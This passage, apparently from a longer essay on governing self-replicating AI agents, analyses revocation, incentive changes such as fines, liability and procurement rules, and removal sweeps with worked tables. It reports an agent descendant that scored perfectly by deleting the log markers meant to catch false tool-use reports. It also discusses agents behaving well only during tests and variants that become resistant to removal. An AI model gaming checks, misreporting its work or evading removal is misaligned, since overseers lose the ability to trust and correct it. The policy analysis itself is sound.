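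It is hard to decide whether to revoke those descendants as well. If 70% of copies keep the habit in each generation, only about 34% of lines of descent still have it after three generations. Revoking the whole family would mostly remove agents without the habit, including some that a hospital or a payroll office depends on. Testing the descendants first is fairer, but the harmful ones can keep multiplying during the tests.

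Revocation could also be abused. A thief who stole the signing key, or a government that wanted to silence a critic's software, could disable thousands of systems at once. Requiring two organisations to approve each revocation would make abuse harder but would slow the response to an emergency. Revocation works only on systems that check signatures, and users of an open-weight model can remove the check. Its developer could therefore offer revocation to cooperative users but could not promise a regulator that it would work on every copy.

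### Changing what earns copies

The remaining option is to make the harmful trait less profitable. In markets with many selectors, this has an advantage over gates and revocation, because people do not have to obey a central authority if their own interests already favour a safer variant.

Harris proposes replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, and setting an upper limit on fitness. Programs that impress their judges would then gain nothing unless they also performed the task. But *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes an objective test that failed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers used markers in an agent's log to detect when it falsely reported having used a tool. One descendant of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The paper argues that if the criterion is faulty, better search only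 improves the score faster.

The token market is an even simpler warning. The price of a token is objective and no agent deceived anyone, yet accuracy collapsed because nobody paid for it. Changing the price could reverse the result. The table shows what a careful agent that writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time would earn per round, compared with a terse one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. These token counts and accuracy rates are the final averages from the two markets.

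| Fine for a wrong answer | Careful agent | Terse agent | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −343 | −60 | Terse |
| 200 | −355 | −240 | Terse |
| 500 | −373 | −510 | Careful |

The two agents do equally well at a fine of about 337 units. A smaller fine would narrow the gap between the careful agent and the terse one, but it would not change which one spreads. Both agents lose money in every row, so a real buyer would also have to pay more per answer. The buyer would need to check the answers too, which is harder for legal advice than for arithmetic.

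Liability can work like the fine when the harm falls on outsiders, who cannot punish a seller by buying elsewhere. Awards have to be large enough to make up for the cases that never reach a court. If a deceptive variant earns its seller an extra $100,000 and victims win compensation one time in 20, the award must exceed $2 million to remove the incentive. Awards of that size could bankrupt small developers or make insurance too expensive for them to stay in business. Liability also favours variants whose harm is hard to trace, unless detection improves.

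One way to divide responsibility for the descendants of an open-weight model is to hold the original developer responsible for traits that were present at release, and the people who modify or operate the model for what they add. Lineage records would help to show where a trait came from. Holding the developer responsible for every descendant would make it liable for changes it never saw and cannot undo, while never holding it responsible would remove a reason to test before release.

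*Procurement rules*, which set conditions on what an organisation may buy, can take effect sooner than a lawsuit. Suppose public bodies account for 30% of new copies and refuse any agent that keeps passwords, while private buyers make 10% more copies of such agents than of others. An agent that keeps passwords then gets 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 copies for every copy of a comparable rival, so the habit becomes less common. But if sellers make a separate version for the public sector, the habit will keep spreading among private buyers. Detailed paperwork would also favour large suppliers, and a fixed test could favour agents that behave well only during the test.

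Anyone who changes the rules should keep measuring for many generations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI types that first evolve under conditions where acting on their own behalf reduces their replication. Soon after conditions change, the alignment observed may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains, because a type that was rare at first can take a long time to spread. Good results in the first month after a rule is relaxed would therefore be weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

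### Why incomplete removal can backfire

When other measures fail, people will try to remove the harmful variant from every computer they can reach. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape from it. This is how bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics and insects to pesticides.

Consider a million copies of an unwanted agent, of which 0.1% have some trait that makes them harder to find. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the resistant ones. If nothing is copied between sweeps, the numbers are:

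| Sweeps | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9,990 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | about 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 3 | about 1 | 1 | 50% |

A tenth of the resistant copies survive each sweep, compared with a hundredth of the others, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies grows tenfold each time. After three sweeps, resistant copies make up about half of the survivors, but only about two copies out of a million are left. The rising share does not mean that removal has failed, and another sweep or two would probably remove the rest.

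If the survivors instead double every day, the total just before the next sweep depends on how often the sweeps take place. The resistant share at each step is the same as before, because both kinds grow equally fast.

| Sweeps completed | Resistant share | Total with a sweep every 2 days | Total with a sweep every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 40,360 | 322,880 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1,758 | 112,538 |
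| 3 | 50% | 128 | 65,503 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 28 | 115,333 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 10 | 338,896 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 4 | 1,074,815 |

The lineage is heading for extinction with a sweep every two days. If the sweeps are five days apart, the total falls three times in a row, but by the sixth round there are more copies than at the start, and nearly all of them are resistant. An operator who watched only the total would think during the decline that the campaign was working. A falling total is therefore reassuring only if the number of resistant copies is falling too.

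Removal succeeds if, for every variant:

(share that survives a sweep) × (growth between sweeps) < 1

Growth of the resistant copies between sweeps must stay below tenfold. At one doubling a day, that allows about 3.3 days between sweeps. A schedule based on the ordinary copies would fail because it would allow 6.6 days. If a new variant lost only half its copies in each sweep, the sweeps would have to take place more than once a day.

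A second method of removal can help if it works differently from the first. If it catches 90% of the resistant copies that the first method misses, only 1% survive both, and the permissible interval returns to 6.6 days. The second method adds little if the same trick hides a copy from both.

The calculation also assumes that a sweep can reach every copy. Boudry points out in Quillette that, after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. A file of weights on a disconnected disk is harder to eradicate than a virus that needs a living host, because someone can still run the file years later. For a widely downloaded open-weight model, the realistic aim is to keep the number of running copies low, and slowing the copying helps as much as improving removal. A gate that made each doubling take two days would double the time allowed between sweeps.
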